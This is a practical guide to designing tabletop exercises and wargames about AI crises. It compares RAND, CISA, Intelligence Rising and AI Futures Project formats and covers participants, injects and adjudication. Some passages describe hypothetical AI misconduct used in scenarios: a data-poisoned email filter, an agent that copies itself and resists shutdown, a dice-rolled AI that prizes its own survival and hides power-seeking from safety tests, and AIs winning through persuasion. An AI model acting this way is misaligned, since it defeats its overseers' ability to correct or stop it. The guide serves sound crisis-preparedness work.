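| Intelligence Rising | 4 to 5 hours, or about 3 in a short version | Usually 8 to 12, in about four teams | Teams choose their actions separately, and the facilitator resolves them together | Gruetzemacher and colleagues; Axios |
| AI Futures Project game | 3 to 4 hours | About 12, each with a role | Rounds of about 30 minutes, each covering one to three months | Adler; Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance |
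| HAIWIRE | 20 minutes or more | A small group | One incident card, then a series of inject cards, all drawn at random | Hogan and Brennen |

RAND's format suits senior people who will spend two hours on an exercise but won't read a briefing pack. The trade-off is that the players' decisions have few consequences. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the same worsening crisis arrives whatever the group recommended in the first. A government can't use this format to learn whether an early shutdown would have contained the damage. An exercise with unprepared players also can't reveal much about whether their department's existing plan is any good.

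CISA's larger exercise brings many organisations together, but more than 50 people can't have one conversation. CISA considers a single group best for about 25 to 30 players and offers separate tables as the alternative, preferably each with its own facilitator and note-taker. With separate tables, nobody hears the whole discussion, and two tables may each assume the other is handling a problem. In its standard package, CISA also encourages players to take as long as they need over a decision, so the package is a poor way to find out whether people can keep up with a fast-moving AI agent.

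Intelligence Rising gives players far more influence over the story but has less institutional detail. In the structured version, each team may take only two policy actions per turn, such as a new law or a negotiation, and players don't have to work out which official signs an order. The game also takes most of a day once people have travelled to it. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work", although a three-hour version exists. He and his colleagues think policymakers may get more from narrower games about specific risks.

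The AI Futures Project's game simplifies institutions even further. Adler sat opposite the players acting as the US President and his chief of staff, and next to a man playing the entire AI safety community. Having one person represent hundreds of organisations leaves out communication failures between them, which are often what goes wrong in a real crisis. The game also assumes very fast progress, and a group that rejects this assumption may spend the session arguing about it.

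HAIWIRE is the easiest format to try. In one incident, a company's navigation app sends drivers towards a wildfire. The players discuss their response and then draw cards called injects, which might add that the company's insurance lapsed long ago or that most of the system's logs from the time of the incident have vanished. Because the cards are drawn at random, the players' decisions don't shape how the crisis develops, and some combinations make little sense. Most of the incidents happen to a company that built or sold the AI system, so a ministry would have to rewrite them. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a longer version, a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, just as the tool is being used to judge a video with grave international consequences.

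Online sessions avoid travel, but players may pay less attention. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that players were more engaged and inventive in person, and that they themselves could follow events across teams more easily. The stories that emerged were much the same in both formats. For quick question-and-answer games, in which the group discusses decisions that don't change the story, Gruetzemacher and colleagues think online sessions work nearly as well. They also suggest using these games to develop longer tabletop exercises quickly. The benefits agency could spend an hour of a staff meeting on a few HAIWIRE cards, then base a full exercise on whatever caused the most confusion.

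### Who should be in the room

CISA requires players to have the authority to speak for their organisation. A junior official sent in place of a director can describe the procedure, but can't say whether the director would take a popular service offline. For an evaluation, the people who would hold the roles in a real crisis should play them. Deputies are sometimes a better choice, since they may well be in charge when a crisis begins at a weekend. Analysts can stand in for officials when the aim is to find out what questions a crisis raises, as they did in part for RAND. But their decisions are weak evidence of what ministers would do, because an analyst doesn't have to protect a department or face voters.

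Smith and colleagues describe how they found their government participants:

1. They looked for current and former officials whose present or last office had dealt significantly with AI policy.
2. They added agencies with large national security responsibilities that AGI might affect.
3. They asked the people they had invited to recommend others, and included policymakers who had worked on AI even if their latest job did not involve it.
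4. They invited people whom RAND's own experts on AI policy suggested.

The organisers found outside analysts in universities and think tanks, and set a date only when they were confident of at least ten participants from varied professional backgrounds. They mixed policymakers who had technical expertise in AI with others who were only interested in it, since both would probably help make decisions in a real crisis.

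The procedure is easy to copy and reaches beyond the people the organisers already know. It also favours people who already take AI seriously, because three of its four steps start from work on AI or from the recommendations of people in that field. An official who has never thought about AI is less likely to be invited, but may well be involved in the response to a real emergency. RAND names the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence community, but no state or city government, although the scenario begins with 26 deaths in Los Angeles. This is reasonable for an exercise about the National Security Council, whose principals are federal officials, but such a group can't speak for the city's hospitals or its mayor.

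Intelligence Rising relied on word of mouth and had the same difficulty to a greater degree. At least 39 of its 43 games included some people with expert knowledge of the field, and the five held at conferences were all at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In an interview in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, a wargame designer says that people from different backgrounds see the issues differently, but that finding people outside the usual circles takes work.

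The benefits agency could follow RAND's steps but start with the office that runs the chatbot, then add every office that a leak would affect, such as the legal department, the press office and the team that makes payments. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists the helpdesk among typical participants, and it would be especially important here because its staff would probably receive the first complaint. The agency would then ask everyone on the list whom they would telephone, and invite some of the people they name. If two offices name different contacts for the same problem, the organisers will learn of the mismatch before the exercise begins.

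### Technical people and affected people

A crisis exercise with too many engineers can become a discussion of the AI model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds tended to concentrate on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. This is the facilitators' impression and was not measured, but it suggests that the mix of players affects an exercise's findings, so the after-action report should state the mix.

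For a group of twelve non-technical officials, one or two technical players seems a sensible number, provided they play the technical people who would really be present. In the benefits agency, one might be the contract manager who deals with the developer. If the real crisis team would have no engineer, the organisers should not add one, because a helpful expert would hide a weakness that the exercise might otherwise reveal.

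Organisers are more likely to forget the people whom the failure would harm. CISA's list of possible planning team members includes regulators, police, suppliers and international partners, but not customers or residents. The AI Futures Project's game has one role for "the press and public". A claimant whose records have leaked may care most about something officials treat as minor, such as whether a violent former partner can now find her address. The agency could invite someone from an organisation that represents claimants and let them make their own decisions during the exercise, including whether to tell members to stop using the chatbot. Officials would then have to respond to those decisions, which is harder than imagining how the public might react.

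The game can also be rebuilt around different interests. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame*, an adaptation of the AI Futures Project's game, included roles for farming companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates and funders, as well as governments and AI developers. The organisers chose participants for their possible influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise. They first ran the original game unchanged to learn how it worked, which is a useful precaution for anyone borrowing a format. Their selection of participants suits a movement that is working out its strategy, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how governments would treat animals, because most of the people playing officials did not hold such jobs themselves.

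### Light and strict role-play

In most CISA tabletops, participants play themselves and discuss what they would do in their normal jobs. RAND asks for what it calls light role-play. A participant playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests and responsibilities but needn't imitate any past or present Secretary, and may go beyond the position's usual concerns. In some of its AGI exercises, RAND drops the roles and asks participants to rely on their own experience.

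Strict role-play is more demanding. In the AI Futures Project's game, each player is supposed to act as the real government or company would, given what it knows and wants. This allows the conflict that an exercise about rivalry needs, but it also makes the result depend on how well players understand the actor they represent. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players from Europe and the United States were much more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones, and players who felt confident didn't necessarily play a role accurately. Even Americans struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents from different parties.

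Playing oneself is best for testing a plan, because the agency needs to know what its own managers would do. Light role-play works for exploration, particularly when the real office-holders won't come, because it lets participants raise good points that their characters might have missed. Organisers should reserve strict role-play for questions about how opponents would react to each other, and should choose people who have worked with, or closely studied, the side they represent. Otherwise, if Europeans play the Chinese side, for example, their decisions may mainly reflect what they believe about China.

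### What the technical briefer may supply

Non-technical participants need someone to explain what has happened. In each turn of RAND's exercise, a subject-matter expert briefs the group and answers clarifying questions, while a separate facilitator leads the discussion. Separating the roles is useful because participants tend to defer to the one person in the room who understands the technology.

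The briefer should explain terms, describe what is known at that point in the story and, if asked, give the technical consequences of an option. In the benefits exercise, the briefer could say that switching off the chatbot would also stop the online form that shares its software, but shouldn't recommend switching it off. At least in a test, the briefer shouldn't volunteer an option nobody has thought of. The briefer also shouldn't give away what a later inject will reveal. In the first turn of RAND's exercise, participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they suspected of the cyberattack. A hint about AI agents would have removed the disagreement that the researchers most needed to observe.

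The organisers should agree on a short fact sheet beforehand so that the briefer doesn't invent answers that change the scenario. When a question goes beyond the sheet, "nobody knows yet" is usually the right reply, and the note-taker should write the question down, because unanswered questions are among the results of an exploration like RAND's. CISA also allows observers to contribute expertise, but only if the facilitator calls on them, which stops a specialist from taking over.

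### Planning time and cost

CISA's guidance assumes that planning will begin at least three months before the exercise. The team agrees on the objectives at its first meeting and settles the scenario and format at a second, about two weeks later. Organisations can combine these two meetings to save time. The team reviews the questions and staffing six to eight weeks before the exercise and sends invitations five to seven weeks before. A full-scale wargame lasting several days can take from a few months to more than a year to prepare.

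Formats also differ widely in how much of the participants' time they take. RAND's exercise takes 20 to 32 person-hours in total, and an ordinary game of Intelligence Rising takes between 32 and 60. CISA's first AI tabletop took more than 200. With the staffing CISA prefers, an exercise for 50 people at five tables also needs a lead facilitator, five table facilitators and five note-takers.

Hays and White put the typical price of hiring an outside firm for an ordinary cybersecurity tabletop exercise at $30,000 to $50,000, though the same paper also says the cost often exceeds $50,000. An AI exercise may also need a specialist to check the scenario. Hays and White propose a cheaper alternative called "micro-tabletops", in which one person or a small team works through a short emergency every week with a chatbot as moderator. This could help an engineer who looks after a single system, but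 it would not reveal, for example, that the legal department and the press office each expect the other to inform the public, because neither would take part.

CISA also advises against letting members of the planning team play, since they know the details of the exercise. This can be hard for a small agency, where the only two people who understand the chatbot may also be the ones best able to write a believable failure. One of them could help with the scenario and serve as the briefer, while the other stays out of the planning and plays. The developer may also replace the model in the three months before the exercise, so the team can choose early which decisions participants will face and leave the details of what the model can do until the final planning meeting.

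## Writing the scenario

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the standard US guidance on emergency exercises, tells planners to settle the purpose, scope, objectives and means of evaluation before they write a story. Many designers prefer to start with the story. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them students. It reports that when designers started building before they had found out what trainees needed, the exercises tended to cover whatever interested the designers. These exercises worked technically but had little effect on participants.

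### From a decision to a list of injects

A scenario writer can start with the decision the exercise should test, then work out what facts would force someone to make it. Suppose the benefits agency wants to learn who would take its chatbot offline on a Sunday. The story needs a leak that the duty officer can't dismiss as a rumour. Waiting until Monday has to put somebody at risk, and switching the chatbot off has to do some harm too, such as taking down the online form that shares its software. If switching it off did no harm, everyone would agree to do it, and the organisers would learn little about how the agency decides. The writer should leave out details that have no bearing on who can act on a Sunday, such as a foreign spy, even if they might make the story livelier.

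The writer then splits the facts into injects, in the order the agency would learn them in a real incident. Each inject needs a time, a sender, a recipient, a question for discussion and an intended outcome. Massachusetts publishes a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* with spaces for most of these, though not for the question. It has separate boxes for the expected action and the expected outcome. A writer might enter a call to the head of digital services as the action, and a record of who made the decision and how long it took as the outcome. The organisers can get that record even if the players do something else.

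An inject has to come from someone who would really have the information. In *Five Guidelines for Creating Effective Disaster Exercise Injects*, Riecker (2016) reports often seeing injects that come from the wrong source, and adds that none should ever come from a player. If an inject announces that the agency's press officer has issued a statement, the player in that role can no longer decide whether to issue one.

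NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber security agency, notes in its handbook that players can answer an inject faster if it has a closed question, such as whether they would inform the media, than if it has an open one about how they would respond. Larger groups need more time for both. Closed questions work well when the organisers want to time a decision. In an exploratory exercise they can leave the players' reasons unstated, so the facilitator should then ask why.

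*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes an exercise about an AI-driven propaganda campaign. The injects run from an ambiguous first sign, through apparent confirmation and pressure to react, to a review afterwards. At each stage, players say how confident they are and what evidence would change their assessment. Organisers can later check whether players changed their minds for the reasons they had given. The exercise is only a proposal, but asking players what would change their assessment would be useful in almost any scenario where the facts arrive slowly.

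### The Spam-A-Less scenario

CISA has since published the scenario of its June 2024 tabletop. It follows an AI email filter called Spam-A-Less from Day 1 to Day 64 through 14 injects. The decisions described below are inferences from the events, not CISA's own discussion questions.

The trouble starts when the email filter Spam-A-Less lets through phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Every filter misses some, so someone first has to notice that this one is missing more than it should. They then have to choose between reporting a faulty product to the supplier and treating the problem as an attack. An organisation may never use a good plan for attacks because the person who saw the problem took it for a software fault.

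The cause turns out to be poisoned training data, meaning that someone tampered with the examples the filter learned from. A company can block one bad email in seconds, but it can't tell by looking at the filter what else the tampering has trained it to let through. The players have to decide whether to keep using a filter that still catches most phishing, and whom to warn. Other customers may have the same filter. A warning would help them, but it might also alert the attackers that they've been found out.

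A fake model update then leaks company documents. Organisations normally install updates to make themselves safer, so this stage tests how they check that an update is genuine and who can halt updates. The players must also judge whether the leak and the poisoned data belong to one campaign or two. The leak brings in people who might have had little to do until then, such as lawyers and the owners of the stolen documents.

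The scenario's 14 injects are spread over 64 days, so the average gap is nearly five days of story time, long enough for a company to investigate or to miss a legal deadline for reporting a breach. However, players skip most of the waiting, when a real team would be tired and unsure whether the problem was over. A scenario about an AI agent that spreads within hours would need a much shorter timeline.

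The exercise itself ran on a much tighter schedule. Fitting 14 injects into four hours leaves about 17 minutes for each, before subtracting time for briefings or breaks. If every inject went to the whole room and all 50 participants wanted to speak, each would have had about 20 seconds. CISA invited AI experts, who presumably didn't need an explanation of poisoned training data. Hospital managers would need one, so anyone adapting the scenario for them should cut several injects.

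### Testing the handover in Module 3

In Module 3, the government players enter knowing nothing about the incident. The people who already know about it have to explain what has happened, and the organisers can observe which facts get through. The module therefore also tests the handover of information, which suits a series about how companies and government share it.

Most tabletops can't test whether clear information reaches decision-makers, which is often the hardest part of a real response. Under the standard ground rules in the *HSEEP Situation Manual Template*, all players receive information at the same time, as they do from RAND's expert briefers. Such briefings are efficient and fair, but a ministry that makes excellent decisions after a clear ten-minute briefing may never get one in a real crisis.

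To use the device, the organisers need a list of the facts the first group holds. After the handover, they can ask the newcomers to write down what they believe has happened and compare the answers with the list. If the company players describe the phishing and the poisoned data but leave out the stolen documents, the facilitator should not fill in the gap for the government players until at least the end of the module, because doing so would erase the result. The notes should also record what the newcomers asked, since a fact may be missing because nobody thought to ask for it.

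An exercise like this probably makes sharing look easier than it is, because the company's lawyers have no real lawsuit to fear and everyone has come to a meeting about cooperation. If the handover still fails, the organisers have found a serious weakness, but a smooth handover is weaker evidence that a real one would work. Smaller organisations can copy the idea cheaply. The benefits agency could keep its press officer out of the room for the first turn, then have the legal team explain the leak to her while a journalist waits on the phone.

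### Near or distant future

Smith and colleagues set RAND's exercises 12 to 18 months ahead because AI improves quickly and they wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon. Participants assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change, so they can discuss existing offices, laws and contacts. Under the standard ground rules in the United States, players must also use only the assets they have now, which makes little sense for a scenario set in 2040.

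Setting a scenario years ahead can help players discuss choices that take years, such as whether to build a national laboratory for testing AI models. It also frees officials from defending current policy. But players can escape any problem by supposing that somebody will have solved it by then. A scenario that tests an existing plan should be set next week.

Near-future scenarios go out of date quickly. RAND set the cyberattack by rogue AI agents in late 2025 or early 2026, a period that has already passed. To reuse such a script, the writer has to change the date and also check whether the AI system in the story is still ahead of real ones.

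### Real or invented places and products

NÚKIB advises giving players more background the more fictional the setting is, because they may otherwise struggle to grasp the story in a short session. Real countries need less explanation, but a leaked script in which a named neighbour attacks the power grid can cause a diplomatic quarrel. NÚKIB recommends visibly marking every document "EXERCISE" so that a forwarded email doesn't start a panic. The label is important when the exercise material includes a convincing news story about leaked medical records.

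Setting an invented product in a real institution is a sensible compromise. Spam-A-Less and FlowGPT are fictional, so players don't need to argue about whether a particular company's model would behave this way, and no company has to defend itself. Because the institution is real, the officials can still use their own powers and phone numbers.

### Known or unknown culprit

Hiding the culprit tests how people act on suspicion, which is why RAND didn't reveal the rogue agents until its second turn. CISA's *Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise Tips* describes how facilitators can create this kind of uncertainty by presenting facts that look innocuous but later prove to have been early signs of trouble, or by adding information that contradicts what players thought they knew. In the benefits agency's story, a routine note about a new language setting could arrive an hour before the first complaint.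 A careful reader must be able to connect the note to the leak, or the organisers can't fairly blame anyone for missing it.

Stating who caused the crisis at the start saves time when the exercise is about something else. A group that needs to decide how to pay claimants for two weeks without a computer system could easily spend the first hour debating whether Russia was involved. The writer can tell them that the developer made a mistake and has admitted it.

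### Accident, misuse or loss of control

The cause of the crisis determines which institutions have something to decide, as the examples in the table show.

| Cause | Example | Decisions it forces | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A chatbot gives one claimant another's address | Who shuts the service, who tells those affected, and who pays | Police and intelligence work |
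| Misuse | Criminals use a model to attack hospitals | Whether to restrict a useful product, and what to demand from its developer | The organisation's own mistakes |
| Attack on the AI system | Someone poisons a filter's training data | Whether to keep relying on a damaged system, and whom to warn | Harm from a system that works as designed |
| Loss of control | An agent keeps copying itself after its operators try to stop it | Which systems to disconnect, and whose help to seek | Everyday failures that the organisation is more likely to meet |

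An agency running its first exercise should usually choose an accident or an attack involving a product it already uses. Players know the product, and the gaps they find will matter even if more dramatic dangers never arise. A loss-of-control scenario suits a national government better, because few local bodies could do much beyond disconnecting their own systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a co-author of the institute's study of loss of control says that in 2026 it isn't about robots. A scenario that opens with robots on the march would give officials poor practice at spotting a real loss of control, which may first appear as odd entries in a computer log.

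### One escalation or a change of direction

In many scenarios, the same problem simply gets worse. For example, more hospitals lose their records, and the same people have less time and fewer staff to respond. This kind of plot suits exercises meant to find when a group would declare an emergency or ask for help. The players' first plan may still be a good one, and the exercise shows how bad the problem can get before that plan fails.

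A change of direction in the scenario tests whether players can abandon a plan. The new fact should undermine something they relied on in the first turn, rather than just add to the bad news. Shamir and colleagues did this by introducing an open-weight rival to FlowGPT, which made the government's influence over a single company far less useful.

The writer should limit the number of such changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and signs that China might have built AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. A real crisis may well combine problems in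 this way, but the combination makes the result hard to use, because a government wouldn't know which of the four problems to plan for first, or whether its officials could have coped with any one of them alone.

### How much technical detail to include

A technical fact belongs in the scenario if it would change somebody's decision. Officials deciding whether to keep using the Spam-A-Less filter might need a paragraph like this one: "Someone has tampered with the examples the filter learned from. It still stops most harmful emails, but the supplier cannot tell which ones it now lets through. A clean version will take three weeks." Each sentence affects their decision. The officials don't need to know how an attacker poisons training data. NÚKIB also advises matching injects to the players' skills, because people who can't follow the material become uncomfortable and lose interest.

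Too little detail leaves participants to interpret the scenario in different ways. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants' advice to the government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what each of them understood by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The researchers learned from this disagreement, but it would have interfered with a test of a response plan, because two players could have followed the same plan correctly and reached opposite conclusions. Unless the exercise is meant to study how participants define AGI, the writer should define it in terms of what the system can do.

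### How scenarios go wrong

When the technology in a scenario is implausible, players argue about whether the events could happen instead of discussing what to do. NÚKIB advises telling them that "you are here to fight the problem, not the scenario". This is reasonable if they are objecting to avoid an awkward decision, but it doesn't fix a bad script. If the person objecting is the only one in the room who has worked with the system, the facilitator should write the objection down. Under the US guidance, subject-matter experts check the scenario during planning, which is a much better time to find errors such as a chatbot emptying a payment system it isn't connected to.

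Some scripts permit only one answer, because an inject makes sense only if the players have just done what the writer expected. For example, one inject may ask whether to switch off the chatbot, and the next may report complaints about the shutdown. Vykopal and colleagues saw this problem with their software, which releases some injects only after a team has taken a particular action. The exercise stalled when trainees missed a step that the designer thought obvious. The same fault is harder to see in a tabletop exercise on paper, because human facilitators can improvise and may push the players towards the expected answer. Vykopal and colleagues recommend checking whether an unexpected route is a valid solution before treating it as a mistake.

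MOREnet, which provides internet services to schools and libraries in Missouri, criticises scripts in which the same thing happens whatever participants decide. It suggests rolling dice to determine whether a proposed measure works or whether a key person is on holiday. Dice make the story less predictable, but a bad roll can make a sensible decision fail for no reason the players can learn from. It is simpler to write two short versions of the next inject, one for each likely decision. Riecker also recommends keeping a few spare injects for players who do nothing, and dropping any inject whose purpose the players have already achieved.

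When an exercise has too many injects, the notes fill up with first reactions and contain few decisions, and the facilitator keeps saying that the group has to move on. Designers may not notice the problem beforehand, because a sequence that looks varied in a diagram can be repetitive in use. Vykopal and colleagues found that a run of identical injects tired their trainees. They suggest keeping an activity only if it serves a learning objective, and having a second designer challenge the first one's ideas. For the benefits agency's question about Sunday, three or four injects would probably be enough.

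The most misleading error is to script what the exercise is supposed to find out. If the script states that nobody at the agency knows who can stop the chatbot, the players will agree that this is a serious gap, and the after-action report may then present it as a discovery. The organisers can check for this by drafting the report's findings from the script alone before the session. Any finding they can already write is an assumption. The script may still need some assumptions to start the story, but the report should list them as assumptions.

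### Rewriting a weak inject

Here is an inject with most of these faults: "Hackers have stolen thousands of claimants' records through the chatbot. The agency has no procedure for switching it off at weekends, so the leak continues. Do you act to protect the public?" The second sentence states a finding that the players should reach themselves, and nobody could answer no to the question. The inject has no sender, and it tells the players that hackers took the records and roughly how many, which a real duty officer wouldn't know for certain on a Sunday morning.

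The rewritten version uses the fault from the earlier example, in which the chatbot leaks records only in one minority language.

| Part of the inject | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Time | Sunday, 10.40 in the story; 20 minutes into the session |
| Sender and channel | An adviser at a claimants' charity, by telephone |
| Recipient | The duty officer alone |
| Message | "Your chatbot has just given my client another woman's address. I tried it myself and got the same address. In English it refuses. Who is dealing with this?" |
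| Question | Does the chatbot stay on until Monday, and who decides? |
| Expected action | The duty officer calls someone whom he or she believes to have the authority |
| Intended outcome | A record of who decided, on what authority and after how long |
| If they switch it off | The online application form stops working, and a claimant calls about tonight's deadline |
| If they leave it on | The charity asks whether it should tell its members to stop using the chatbot |
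| If nobody decides within ten minutes | A second adviser calls with another address |

The duty officer now has to pass on what the caller said, so the inject also tests a small handover like the one in Module 3. The players may find that the agency has a good weekend procedure, a finding the first version ruled out. They can defend either decision, since one leaked address is serious but so is a missed deadline for someone who needs the money.

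A colleague who won't be playing can test the inject in a few minutes. The writer reads out the message and asks the colleague to argue for leaving the chatbot on, then for switching it off. If either argument sounds absurd, the writer needs to change the facts, perhaps by moving the claimants' deadline or making the leaked address belong to a woman in hiding.

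## Playing the AI system and deciding what happens next

Nobody has to play the benefits agency's chatbot, because it keeps leaking records in one language whatever the duty officer says. An AI agent that resists shutdown is harder to include in an exercise, because its next move should depend on what the players have just tried. Someone has to choose that move, even though in many scenarios the agent is supposed to be more capable than anyone in the room.

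Adler writes that when the AI Futures Project's organisers asked him to play a rogue AI, he immediately realised that he was "not actually a superintelligence" and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

Choosing the AI's moves is part of adjudication, which means deciding how participants' actions affect the simulated world. When organisers adjudicate ordinary actions, such as a minister's attempt to take over a company, they can ask a lawyer or look up what happened in similar cases. They have no similar cases to look up when deciding how a system far beyond human ability would respond to a shutdown order.

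### Four ways to supply the AI's moves

| Who decides | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | Organisers write the AI's behaviour before the session | Every group faces the same AI | The AI can't react to a good plan |
| The facilitator | One person judges what each plan would achieve, often with dice | Players can try anything | The result depends on that person's beliefs about AI |
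| A human player | Someone pursues goals assigned to the AI | The AI can lie, bargain and look for gaps in a plan | It is no cleverer than the person playing it |
| A language model | Software writes the AI's moves, or judges everyone's | Organisers can run many games cheaply | Players may mistake the software's habits for the behaviour of a future AI |

A script is usually the best choice for testing officials. RAND scripted its rogue agents and FlowGPT, so specialists could check the AI's behaviour in advance and different groups could respond to the same events. The other three methods make more sense for exploring how a contest between people and an AI might develop.

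A facilitator can respond to a plan nobody foresaw, but has to do so within a minute or two. One person who had played two AI games wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, and felt that the game master's hurried decisions limited the simulation. Large wargames often use a "white cell", a separate group that only adjudicates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend one when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's objectivity. They also describe matrix games, in which a grid helps the adjudicator weigh an action against the resources behind it.

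Organisers can give the person playing the AI unfair advantages, such as a partner to plan with or a look at the other teams' secret orders. No one knows how many of these advantages would make the player as capable as a superhuman system.

A language model can also replace the facilitator. In a game from Contrary Research, based on the *AI 2027* forecast, five teams submit their decisions privately and an AI game master works out the results. The organisers promise that the results depend only on the quality of each team's strategy and negotiation, not on dice or luck. But they must depend on how the model evaluates strategy, which players can't inspect, and a team may gain more from a well-written order than from a sensible one.

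### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising combines a facilitator's judgement with dice and a points system. It began as free role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players in the unstructured games could attempt anything, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", their beliefs about how AI, companies and governments behave. The designers then added rules to explore particular questions, such as how US-China relations affect which technologies get built. The game now has five versions for different audiences, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*. The findings from 43 games concern the online version, which some groups played together in one room.

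Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget, a capacity for AI research, and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. Each turn covers about two years.

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team writes down its policy actions in its own words, without knowing what the others will do.
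3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on earlier ones. One branch covers language and models of the world. The other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings.
4. A team can keep any of these choices secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team the result.
5. The facilitator resolves all the choices together, using the scores and dice, and describes the new state of the world.

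Adjudication takes the most skill in the last step. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may call for a dice roll to represent opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's to represent a lawsuit. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the parties put little work into verification.

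New AI products also bring "concerns", such as disinformation. Unaddressed concerns reduce a global stability score that starts at 7 out of 10. Every second turn, a dice roll adjusted for events such as unemployment decides the American presidential election.

The technology at the top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. No participant plays the AI. Each team that deploys such a system rolls to determine whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. No one has to think like a superintelligence, but the game can't show how an AI might deceive its developers or exploit a dispute between governments.

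In one online game, according to its players' written account, the American team negotiated an agreement over six years of game time to stop nearly all work on more capable AI. China had been secretly building cyber power, and a team won if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else for a round, so the Americans let Alphabet develop cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet's player pursued human-level AI instead, and did it openly because he hadn't understood how secret actions worked. China attacked the company, and the Americans responded with nuclear weapons.

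The Americans gave way because of a rule about winning, and Alphabet's player revealed Alphabet's plans because of a misunderstanding, so this is weak evidence that treaties are fragile. The move surprised the facilitator, who thought afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its plans secret.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators each listed their own answers to questions such as which storylines kept recurring, then sorted them into groups in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. They did not code recordings of the games and had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They had also exchanged lessons throughout, as they acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence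 than agreement among three independent observers.

Companies raced each other in almost every game in which they published their research. They recruited each other's scientists and favoured projects that would speed up later ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (a model's parameters) as one of the most common events. The victims often learned of the theft only near the end of the game, when a rival turned out to have everything they had built.

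In the games, companies spent much time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then put most of their own research into making AI more capable. As they neared the top of the technology tree, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the arguments for caution well.

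Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, at least one team with significant research capacity usually cheated. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leading side to prevent deployment. The facilitators came to think a good ending often required a promise that each country would keep its own form of government, because otherwise the losing side had little reason to let the winner proceed.

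Some games went well. The better endings usually involved governments that started cooperating early and built trust over years, or a pause before the most advanced systems arrived. In almost every game, at least one team argued for safety, sometimes only from the middle onwards, but this didn't guarantee a good result.

### Dice for the AI's values

In the AI Futures Project's game, the AI is a character, and dice determine its goals before play starts. These goals can match human interests, conflict with them, or do some of both. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. The dice reflect the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. They also stop the person playing the AI from picking the kind of villain they would most like to play.

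This arrangement makes the other players decide how far to trust an adviser whose aims they don't know, which a safety roll can't do. In one game, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's tendency to seek power because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Officials could learn from that mistake without knowing how such tests work. But the person playing the AI decided what it would avoid, so the episode doesn't show that real tests would fail in the same way.

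The player who described that game had taken part in two variants. In one, the US government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect, and it led an international pause. The humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributes this to the United States having more computing power and influence. China gains from accepting an American offer to pause, because it would otherwise probably lose the race. But it has little to offer an American government that doesn't want to stop. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China hardly any time to catch up.

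This is a reasonable argument about bargaining power, but two games can't confirm it. The players' decisions and the AI's goals could vary between games, as could the choice of government. Another participant in the second game thought China had simply been too timid. The AIs also gained much of their influence by persuading people, and the player wasn't sure real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. If the facilitator had ruled that persuasion worked less often, China might have had a better chance.

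### Players or rules

A pattern that recurs in 43 games may come from how people behave in a race or from rules that all 43 games shared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game mechanics connected with many of their patterns. The table lists some of these mechanics with suggested changes, which the designers have not reported testing.

| Pattern | Rule that may encourage it | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
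| Companies race | A team can win alone | Let all the teams win together if the AI is safe |
| Teams steal research | Teams can build cyber power in secret and win with it | Announce every team's cyber score each turn |
| Companies put off safety work | The safety roll comes only at deployment | Add a small accident earlier if safety research lags |
| Teams break agreements | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will cheat | Wait for a team to propose cheating |
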